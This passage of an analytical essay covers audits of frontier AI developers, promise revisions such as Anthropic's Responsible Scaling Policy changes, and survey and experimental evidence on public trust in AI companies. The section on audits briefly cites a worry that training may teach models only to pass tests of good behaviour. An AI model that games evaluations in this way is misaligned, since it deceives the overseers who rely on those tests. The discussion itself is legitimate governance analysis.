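Some lawmakers also support outside evaluation. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". California lawmakers want to station safety auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). OpenAI has its own plan, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the plan gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than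 on how risks would be measured or who would assess them.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. One common objection is that strict rules protect large companies from new competitors. For example, a €10 million audit would cost 0.05% of annual sales for a developer that sells €20 billion a year, but 20% for a start-up that sells €50 million. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that regulation should restrain the race between AI companies, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and objects to letting the industry police itself.

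Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Exempt start-ups may still bear some of the burden, since their customers can ask for the same certificate that the law requires of larger rivals. Exemptions could also leave out a company that has few sales but builds a dangerous model. It would be better to require testing based on what a model can do, and to pay for small developers' tests from public funds or a levy on the industry.

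Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason for other people to write the details of the proposals, particularly the thresholds and the rules for licensing evaluators. It doesn't show that the proposals themselves are wrong. A rule that made every developer admit inspectors would bind Anthropic too.

### Checking less often

If trusting someone means not continually checking on them, a society that audits its developers may seem not to trust them.

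Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* helps answer this objection. It treats trust as relying on someone or something with little or no monitoring, and distinguishes three forms. In simple trust, a person relies on something without checking it but has no view about whether it is trustworthy. In reflective trust, she believes it is trustworthy but may keep checking. In paradigmatic trust, she checks less *because* she believes it is trustworthy. Ideally, her belief is also justified and her trust is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. A doctor who thinks an AI system is trustworthy but isn't free to check its results doesn't have paradigmatic trust in it, because her belief isn't the reason she doesn't check. Most of the public is in the same position with AI developers.

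A few checks can justify skipping many others, so people can monitor a developer less once it has a good track record. Suppose a developer runs 200 safety tests a year and promises to record every failure. Each year, an auditor picks 10 tests at random and compares the developer's records with the original data. If the developer has falsified 20 of the 200 records, the auditor has a 66% chance of finding at least one false record. If the developer falsified 20 every year, the auditor would find no false records three years in a row only about 4% of the time. After three such years, the auditor could reasonably check fewer records, and the public would have good reason to believe the ones nobody had checked.

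An auditor can check a developer's reported test results by checking a sample of 10, but this works only if the developer can't predict which tests the auditor will pick. A developer that knows can report those 10 honestly and falsify the rest.

Occasional checks can also make a selfish developer behave honestly. Suppose falsifying one record saves it €1 million, and getting caught would cost it €30 million in fines and lost business. A 5% chance of a check then makes the expected cost of falsifying the record €1.5 million, which is more than the developer would save. Such honesty lasts only as long as the checks do. The auditor can therefore check less often if the developer has a good record, but can't safely stop without better evidence of why the developer behaved well.

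Sampling works well for promises that a developer keeps or breaks many times a year, but it does little to check a single decision to release a dangerous model. If a developer falsified just one of its 200 records, the auditor would have only a 5% chance of finding it, and that record might be the one that mattered. When decisions are rare and have very serious consequences, someone independent should check every one.

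Ferrario and Loi also note an apparent paradox, that to trust medical AI the public must trust doctors *not* to trust the AI completely. A patient can relax because her doctor stays alert. Similarly, everyone else can stop checking developers partly because auditors remain suspicious of them, so auditing developers doesn't have to mean that the public distrusts them.

### Learning to pass the audit

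Developers may become good at passing audits instead of becoming safe. Brundage and colleagues list this among the main dangers to their 2026 proposal, which could turn into a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the industry. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* describes how a minimum standard becomes the goal because nobody rewards developers for exceeding it. Cotra worries that training may only teach models to pass tests of good behaviour.

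People also adapt to audits. If auditors read a company's internal messages, managers may discuss awkward results by phone. If auditors examine released models most closely, a developer may keep its riskiest model for its own staff. Both changes would make the next audit's results look better without breaking any rule.

Auditors can make it harder for developers to tailor their systems to the tests by choosing their own measures, changing them without notice and keeping some test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom, within a standard process that also lets the developer correct factual errors. These aims conflict somewhat, since a developer can't easily challenge a test it has never seen. One compromise is to publish what the auditors measure but not the questions.

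The better safeguard is to compare audit results with later incidents. Suppose that, over three years, 8 of 40 developers that passed an audit have a serious incident, and so do 9 of 40 similar developers that failed it. In that case, the audit result is almost useless as a guide to safety, however thorough the audit looks. This comparison requires developers to report incidents whether or not they passed an audit, and someone other than the auditors to count them.

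## What a gap between stated values and conduct shows

When an audit or an incident reveals that a developer has not done what it said, people may be right to distrust it, but developers fall short for different reasons. A developer might be unable to do what it promised, which is a failure of competence. It might have said something it knew to be false, which is a failure of honesty. Or it might have meant the promise and given it up once keeping it became expensive, which is a failure of commitment.

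### Six kinds of gap

Suppose Larkfield, the careful developer in the earlier examples, has promised that an outside laboratory will test every model before release. Its words and conduct could differ in at least six ways.

| Gap | Example | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | Larkfield releases a model without sending it to the laboratory | Commitment, and honesty if Larkfield hides it |
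| Openly revised promise | Larkfield announces in March that from June the laboratory will test only its largest models | Commitment |
| Claim that was never true | Larkfield advertises "every model independently tested" but has never hired a laboratory | Honesty |
| Inability to deliver | Larkfield sends the model, but its engineers can't get it to run on the laboratory's computers | Competence |
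| Conflict between two stated values | Larkfield has promised to publish every test result and also to publish nothing that helps people make weapons, and one result would help them | Competence, since Larkfield should have foreseen the conflict |
| Public messages that differ from lobbying | Larkfield's chief executive calls for compulsory outside testing while its lobbyists try to remove it from a bill | Honesty about what the company wants |

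Dishonesty usually damages trust the most, because so much of the evidence about a developer comes from the developer. If Larkfield is merely bad at arranging tests, people can still believe its account of the tests it did arrange, but if it lied about having a laboratory, they also have to doubt its system cards and incident reports.

Few companies would admit that they broke a promise to save money, and many would say that keeping it had proved impossible. Outsiders can check that claim by looking at what the company did before the deadline. Larkfield's claim that it couldn't keep its promise is believable if it had paid for the laboratory's time and warned people as soon as the engineers ran into trouble, but not if it had never set aside money for testing.

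A single conflict between two values shows little, since Larkfield will go against one of them whatever it does. A series of conflicts is more informative. Suppose Larkfield has faced ten, each with one option cheaper than the other, and chose the cheaper option nine times. If cost played no part and Larkfield was equally likely to choose either option, the chance of it choosing the cheaper one at least nine times would be about 1%. Its record would therefore be good reason to doubt that it was weighing its values against each other at all.

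Lobbying is harder to judge, because a company can sincerely want a safety law and still oppose a badly written one. It helps to look at the changes its lobbyists ask for. Asking for a clearer definition of "outside laboratory" is consistent with the chief executive's speeches, but asking to delete the requirement without offering a replacement is not.

None of these gaps shows that outside testing is a bad idea. A doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking.

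### What companies have disclosed

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's documents for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%.

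These scores measure what each company disclosed, not how many of its promises it kept. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company broke its promise. It could also mean that the company kept its promise but didn't publish its security measures, which could help a thief, or that it had little to protect, since some of the companies that signed largely don't develop models.

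The scores can also be too high. One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Since the evidence came only from the companies, a company might have earned the point by describing its team well, even if nobody listened to that team.

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. They may be more conscientious or may just publish more. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

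The study is most convincing about the commitments themselves. Their wording was often vague, and nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The second answer would help show whether a commitment had any effect.

### Grades from a campaigning institute

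The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes somewhat closer to judging conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Besides company documents, it used news reports, outside safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

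The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. It also concludes that the reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

There are reasons for caution. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add whatever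 safety controls they need.

The institute's views affect some findings more than others. Anyone can compare two versions of a document to check whether a company weakened a pledge to pause. It is largely a matter of judgement whether a chief executive's speeches are more reassuring than the company's conduct justifies, and a panel with different views might have reached a different conclusion.

Some of the cases behind these findings are ambiguous. By mid-2026, OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that such calls applied only if other companies stopped too, and that no company promised to go first. This position can be sincere, just as a country can sincerely favour mutual disarmament while refusing to disarm alone. But such a country should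 work hard for a treaty, and the institute recommends that both companies align their public policy positions with their stated commitments. OpenAI has taken a step in that direction by asking Congress to make safety requirements mandatory.

Meta's case looks more like a broken promise. Its written policy for protecting whistleblowers scored reasonably well, but the institute says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. An employee who had read only the policy would have thought it safer to speak up than it was. Incompetence probably doesn't explain this, because companies enforce contracts deliberately.

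xAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the institute found no procedure connecting those thresholds to decisions about release. If that is right, xAI could exceed its own limits without breaking any promise. Someone who counted only broken promises would miss this completely, because xAI never made the promise that mattered.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The change with the best public record is Anthropic's. The company published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still called the policy "a public commitment" and said that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If a model in training turned out to need stronger security than the company had, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training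 until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL-3 is the third of its levels of safeguards.)

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strongest safeguards are now mostly among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The exceptions to the promise to pause, which existed from the start, have grown.

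| Version | When Anthropic said it would pause or delay | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | When its ability to build models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2024–25 | When it could not put the required safeguards in place | If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
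| February 2026 | For very capable models, if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk | In most other situations |

Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will publicly grade its progress toward them.

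Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Such ambiguous evidence made a weak case for asking anyone else to stop. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

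These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was changing the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice.

The company answered the complaint that it had gone back on its word by saying that the policy "was always planned to be a living document". This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Version 2.2 includes a procedure for changing the policy with the approval of Anthropic's board, and a footnote sets out the exception for reckless competitors. Anyone who read the whole document would have known that its wording could change.

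Critics answer that Anthropic's staff had told people something stronger. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the line "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had only said where the lines were, not that they would never move.

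Hubinger's defence fits the words he used, and Habryka's account is one person's memory of private conversations. But people less critical of the change report the same impression. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but write in a personal capacity. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. A contract can be implied as well as written, so the footnote isn't a full answer to the complaint.

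There seem to be two gaps between what Anthropic said and what it did, one in its commitment and one in its honesty. It openly revised a promise in February 2026, and before that it had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, they heard that it had never promised not to.

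The timing of a revision matters because people act on the original promise in the meantime. In Hawley's example, a parent drinks wine because a friend has promised to drive the daughter home. If the friend cancels at six o'clock, the parent can stay sober and fetch her, but by eleven it is too late, however good his reason. Anthropic revised its policy early in one respect, since it had not yet reached the levels where the old promise would have been hardest to keep. But the new policy took effect on the day it was announced, and Mowshowitz writes that people had already made major life decisions, and decided whether to support Anthropic, based on what they took to be its commitments.

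Many of the critics complain mainly about what Anthropic owes to the people who believed its promise, and don't think the company should have kept it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic admitted it would not keep its promises instead of breaking them quietly later.

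Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits the risk will not cause the scandal that breaking a pause commitment would have. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic also still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In their view, it could keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the exception, or drop it openly and explain why, and they prefer the last option.

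That seems right if those were the only choices, but Williams and Freund mention others. Anthropic could have dropped the pause and still promised, for example, to require board approval for every release above a certain capability level, or to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals. Neither depends on what competitors do. The argument about competition explains why Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise much better than it explains why it didn't add less demanding ones.

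Anthropic has gone on revising the policy. By 8 July 2026 it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it voluntarily delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company pushed the start back by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

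Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because a developer can continue other research while one training run waits. In the project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough.

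The estimate is a good guide to the delay's effect on public safety, which is small, but a poorer guide to Anthropic's commitment, which depends on what the company gave up. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so within two weeks of listing it was telling new shareholders that its next product would be late.

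The delay is also weak evidence against the company's harsher critics. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, did not think the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow down, and two months later his company did so, at least slightly. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but a six-week delay is probably too short to hold him to that.

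But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the delay, so it doesn't replace the promise the company gave up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made this point about earlier slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Outsiders could check, at least roughly, whether a model had reached a threshold, but they can't check what Anthropic's leaders believe.

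### How far a gap should lower trust

The invented audit figures from earlier can also show how much a gap should change someone's mind. Out of 1,000 developers of each kind, 950 keepers and 300 non-keepers would pass the audit, so a developer that passed would have a 76% chance of being a keeper.

Even keepers sometimes break a promise, for instance because of a flood. Suppose that 10% of keepers and 50% of non-keepers break one in the year after the audit, so non-keepers are five times as likely to do so. Suppose also that 20% of keepers and 30% of non-keepers openly revise a promise, so non-keepers are 1.5 times as likely to revise one.

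| What people learn after the audit | Keepers (of 950) | Non-keepers (of 300) | Chance that the developer is a keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 950 | 300 | 76% |
| It broke a promise | 95 | 150 | 39% |
| It openly revised a promise | 190 | 90 | 68% |

The breach lowers the estimated probability that the developer is a keeper from above 50% to below it, while the revision lowers it by only eight points. People may well react to anything that looks like hypocrisy more strongly than this evidence warrants.

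The ratio of 1.5 doesn't apply to every revision. If Brackley, the less careful developer, openly raised its limit from 20 to 25 the week after its model scored 23, that would be about as bad a sign as a breach. A revision is less worrying if it comes long before the promise would restrict the developer, and if the developer's reason would also apply to changes that cost it money.

One of Anthropic's smaller changes looks awkward by this standard. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, the company narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't depend much on the few employees who could steal a model. That may be correct, but a company struggling to meet the standard would also have had good reason to say it.

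Small revisions also add up. If non-keepers are 1.5 times as likely as keepers to make each one, four of them lower the estimate from 76% to about 38%, nearly the same drop as from one breach. This holds only if each revision weakens the promise and is separate evidence. Four changes made for one good reason should count roughly as one, and a change that makes a promise stricter should raise the estimate. Later conduct can also raise it. If keepers are twice as likely as non-keepers to accept a costly delay that nobody required, accepting one raises the estimate for a developer from 68% to about 81%.

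Nobody knows the real rates, so the table can't show how far trust in Anthropic should have fallen in February or recovered in November. A single percentage also doesn't show what kind of gap it was. If spies steal a model that a developer tried hard to protect, people should trust the developer's security less, but they have no new reason to doubt its test results.

### Modest promises and ambitious ones

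A developer that keeps modest promises may deserve more trust than one that only partly keeps ambitious promises, depending on what the second developer says about its failures.

Suppose hospitals use ten makes of scanner, with 100 hospitals using each make. One company promises to test its scan-reading AI on four makes and does so. Another promises to test on all ten but tests on only seven. If the second company doesn't disclose this, 300 hospitals will use its product wrongly believing that it was tested on their make of scanner. The first company leaves 600 hospitals without a test, but they know this and can run their own. The first company is therefore safer to deal with, even though it did less testing.

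If the ambitious company instead announces which three makes it missed, only 300 hospitals have to run their own tests, and none is misled. That makes it the better company to buy from. It still has a worse record of keeping promises, so a hospital should be careful about relying on its next one, but its honesty makes the shortfall much less dangerous. Anthropic's roadmap attempts something similar by setting high goals and publicly grading its progress. This will work only if the company reports its bad grades as readily as its good ones, and the public has to take its word for most of the grades.

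Another problem with rewarding modesty is that a developer can keep every promise by making hardly any. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no published safety framework, so it had no pause pledge to weaken, but the Future of Life Institute still gave it a failing grade and ranked Anthropic, which had weakened its pledge, first. A perfect record on easy promises is also little evidence of how a developer would behave when a promise became hard to keep, which is when the public most needs the developer to keep it.

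The claim is therefore right about whose word people can rely on, provided that keeping the modest promises requires some sacrifice. But it doesn't hold as a general ranking of developers, because someone choosing between them also needs to know what they do.

### Whether revising a promise should cost anything

Developers and their defenders sometimes argue, with some force, that companies will stop making promises if people punish every revision. Suppose a precise promise would bring a developer €10 million in extra business, but there is a 40% chance that it will have to revise it. If customers and the press treat a revision as harshly as a breach, and either costs the developer €30 million, the expected cost is €12 million, so a developer that cares only about money makes no promise. If an open revision costs €10 million instead, the expected cost is €4 million and the promise is worth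 making.

Treating revisions and breaches alike also rewards secrecy. A developer that can no longer keep its promise might lose €30 million by saying so, and the same amount if it broke the promise quietly and got caught. With a 50% chance of getting caught, it would expect to lose only €15 million by staying quiet. If an open revision cost €10 million instead, the developer would lose less by being honest. Legal penalties for false statements also encourage honesty.

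Strict promises can distort what a company admits, even to itself. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for the February change. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

But an open revision should still carry some penalty, though clearly a smaller one than a breach the developer tried to hide. Without a penalty, any developer could make a grand promise, collect the €10 million, and withdraw the promise just before it mattered. Developers who wouldn't keep their promises would make them as readily as those who would, so a promise would be as weak a form of evidence as a published principle.

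The argument also applies only to punishment. Customers can choose to keep their contracts and journalists can choose to be kind, but the revision is still evidence. Someone who lowers her estimate from 76% to 68% because of it is not punishing the developer, and it would be odd to ask her to stay at 76% to encourage other companies.

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by stating in the promise how it may be revised. Mowshowitz points out that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. Larkfield could promise to give 90 days' notice of any change, to apply no change to a model already in training, and to name in advance the conduct by competitors that would release it from the promise. If it later revised the promise within those terms, it would still be keeping its word, and anyone relying on the promise would have 90 days to make other arrangements.

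## What public trust responds to

Using the invented audit figures, someone weighing the evidence would lower her estimate of a developer by eight points if it openly revised a promise and by 37 if it broke one. Few people have the time or information to do this, but they still form views about how far to trust AI and its makers. Surveys roughly measure that trust, and experiments show some of what changes people's minds.

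### How much trust there is

Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had "not too much" or none, the same share as in August 2024. A slightly larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%.

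These averages hide a political split. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar levels of confidence in companies in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in them. The share who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so people were probably judging partly by who was in charge. That can be reasonable, because a new government may regulate differently. The split over companies is harder to explain by evidence, since both parties were judging the same companies, though they may want different things from them.

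In a second survey, of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June, 52% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37% were more concerned in 2021. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026) notes that the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the new wording hardly explains the rise, because only 38% were more concerned when it was used in December 2022. The figure reached 52% by August 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous, and has barely moved since, through three years of safety pledges, some of them later weakened. But between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to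 64.

People can worry about AI, or dislike the companies that make it, without distrusting either. In the June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but someone may fear for her job because she believes AI companies will deliver what they promise. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, a survey from autumn 2026. A negative opinion does not necessarily imply distrust, since a smoker, for example, can dislike tobacco companies and still be sure of what is in the packet.

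Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI *responsibly*, but the share ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Pew found that same spring that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*. When Pew used a five-point confidence scale in February 2026, only 25% had at least some confidence. Opinion may have shifted a little, but the wording and the choice of answers probably account for much of the difference, so a gap of a few points between two polls means very little.

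### Use without trust

The share of US adults who told Pew they use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had *ever used* one and in 2026 whether they *ever use* one, but this change should, if anything, have lowered the 2026 figure. Confidence in the companies that make AI did not rise along with use, which suggests that using AI is not a sign of trust in those companies.

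Many people use AI but distrust it. In a poll with *The Economist* from 13 to 16 February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and that 58% trusted it little or not at all. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans were in both groups.

People can reasonably ask a chatbot for recipes without trusting it, since a bad recipe does little harm. Other uses carry more risk. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice, and 10% for emotional support. Some may check the answers with a doctor or a friend, while others may have nobody else to ask. Avoiding chatbots is also poor evidence of distrust, since more non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason (60%) than doubts about accuracy (45%).

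Stated trust and behaviour can also differ in the other direction. Everett and colleagues review studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, perhaps because they were anxious about new technology. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

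Use and trust are related. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and Stanford HAI reports that employees in India, China and Nigeria were among the most likely both to use AI at work and to trust it. Trust may lead people to use AI, or the reverse. The survey was online, and in Nigeria it reached mostly educated city dwellers, so some of the pattern may come from who answered.

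### Why no survey can show warrant

*Why we believe chatbots* calls trust in a chatbot calibrated when a person's willingness to act on its answers matches how accurate those answers are. A survey can measure the willingness but not the accuracy. It also can't show what caused the willingness, and whether trust or distrust is warranted depends on that cause.

Suppose three people tell Pew they have no confidence in AI companies. The first compared two versions of a developer's safety framework and saw that the later one promises less. The second watched a film about killer robots. The third lost money to a fraudster who used a cloned voice, and blames every company that makes AI. Pew records the same answer for all three, but only the first person's distrust seems to depend on how developers have treated their promises.

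Singapore's 81% trust figure is just as hard to interpret. The government may regulate AI well, or Singaporeans may trust their government on most things. To find out, researchers would have to assess the regulation separately and then see whether trust fell when the regulation got worse.

Polls about individual executives are even less connected to the evidence, because respondents can give an opinion of an executive without being able to describe anything the company makes. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents in one poll distrusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, about 75% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and 81% distrusted Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

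Surveys could show whether the public reacts to a developer's conduct if pollsters asked the same question just before and just after that conduct changed. Pew finished its February interviews on the 23rd, the day before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so the 59% can't reflect any reaction to that change. The June question can't serve as a follow-up because it was about AI in daily life, not about companies.

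### What makes a company or a chatbot look trustworthy

Experiments can at least isolate causes. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a February 2024 experiment in which 600 people in Singapore each graded 40 imaginary AI companies based on short descriptions. The descriptions combined five features, each at one of three levels. The researchers treated each participant's first 13 grades as practice. The table shows how many points each feature added compared with its lowest level. A company at the lowest level on all five features scored about 2.9.

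| Feature | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains selectively how its AI works: +0.87 | Explains fully: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Foresees benefits to society but ignores customers' feedback: +0.69 | Also uses the feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Follows national standards, not just its own: +0.47 | Follows international standards: +0.62 |
| Training data | Large amount of public data: +0.43 | Small amount designed for the task: +0.02 |
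| Reliability | Copes with some complex situations: +0.12 | Copes with many: +0.14 |

Full explanations added 13 times as much as the highest reliability. When participants later chose between pairs of companies that each had one good feature, they preferred the transparent company 72% of the time and the reliable one 38% of the time.

This doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether AI works. Even the least reliable company's product could do its job in standard conditions, and none of the descriptions gave an error rate. Participants might have cared a great deal if one product had missed twice as many tumours as another. They were also fairly young, with an average age of 32, and came from the country with the highest trust in its government's regulation of AI.

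The results for transparency are more worrying. Participants never saw an explanation, only a sentence saying that the company provided one. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may expect others in society to examine the explanations for them. That is reasonable if somebody does, just as airline passengers can rely on inspectors. But a company that explained its technology selectively still got nearly half the credit for full explanations, and more than it would have got for following international standards. A company that chooses what to explain can easily leave out bad news, so participants seem to have given selective explanations too much weight relative to standards set by others.

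Customer feedback has a similar weakness. It may help a company improve its product, but a company that eagerly collects feedback can still hide a failed safety test.

People judge chatbots somewhat differently from companies. In *When the bot walks the talk*, Lalot and Bertram (2024) ran two pilot studies with 313 people and a main study with 1,001. Participants read sample conversations with an invented chatbot called Conversea, then imagined using it. In some versions the chatbot was personalised; for instance, it addressed users by name and referred to earlier conversations.

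People found the personalised chatbot more capable, more benevolent and more human, and were more willing to use it, but they did not trust it significantly more. Its human manner, rather than trust, explained their willingness to use it. This is another case where use would be a misleading measure of trust. It matters commercially because a developer can attract users by making a chatbot friendlier without making it more honest.

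In both versions, trust was more closely associated with the chatbot's perceived ability and integrity than with its perceived benevolence. Kern (2025), in *Conversing with chatbots*, quotes Lalot's observation that participants attributed these qualities to the AI directly, "not just to the company behind it". It is sensible to look for integrity, but these ratings don't show whether a chatbot is honest. The experiment also varied personalisation rather than integrity, so the link between integrity and trust is a correlation between participants' own ratings.

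### Lies about using AI

In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), *AI-washing*, 401 US participants imagined buying health insurance from an invented company, which told customers either that it used AI or that it didn't. They then imagined falling ill, receiving less money than they expected, and learning whether the insurer had used AI to calculate their cover. Finally, they rated their attitude to the company from 1 to 7.

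| | Insurer used AI | Insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI | 2.49 | 2.44 (false boast) |
| Said it did not use AI | 2.12 (false denial) | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare each lie with the same statement when it was true. On that comparison, false denial lowered attitudes by 1.27 points, a drop almost as large as the typical spread of the ratings (standardised effect *d* = 0.97). It also made people less willing to renew their policies (*d* = 0.78) and more inclined to feel betrayed (*d* = 0.85). False boasting had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

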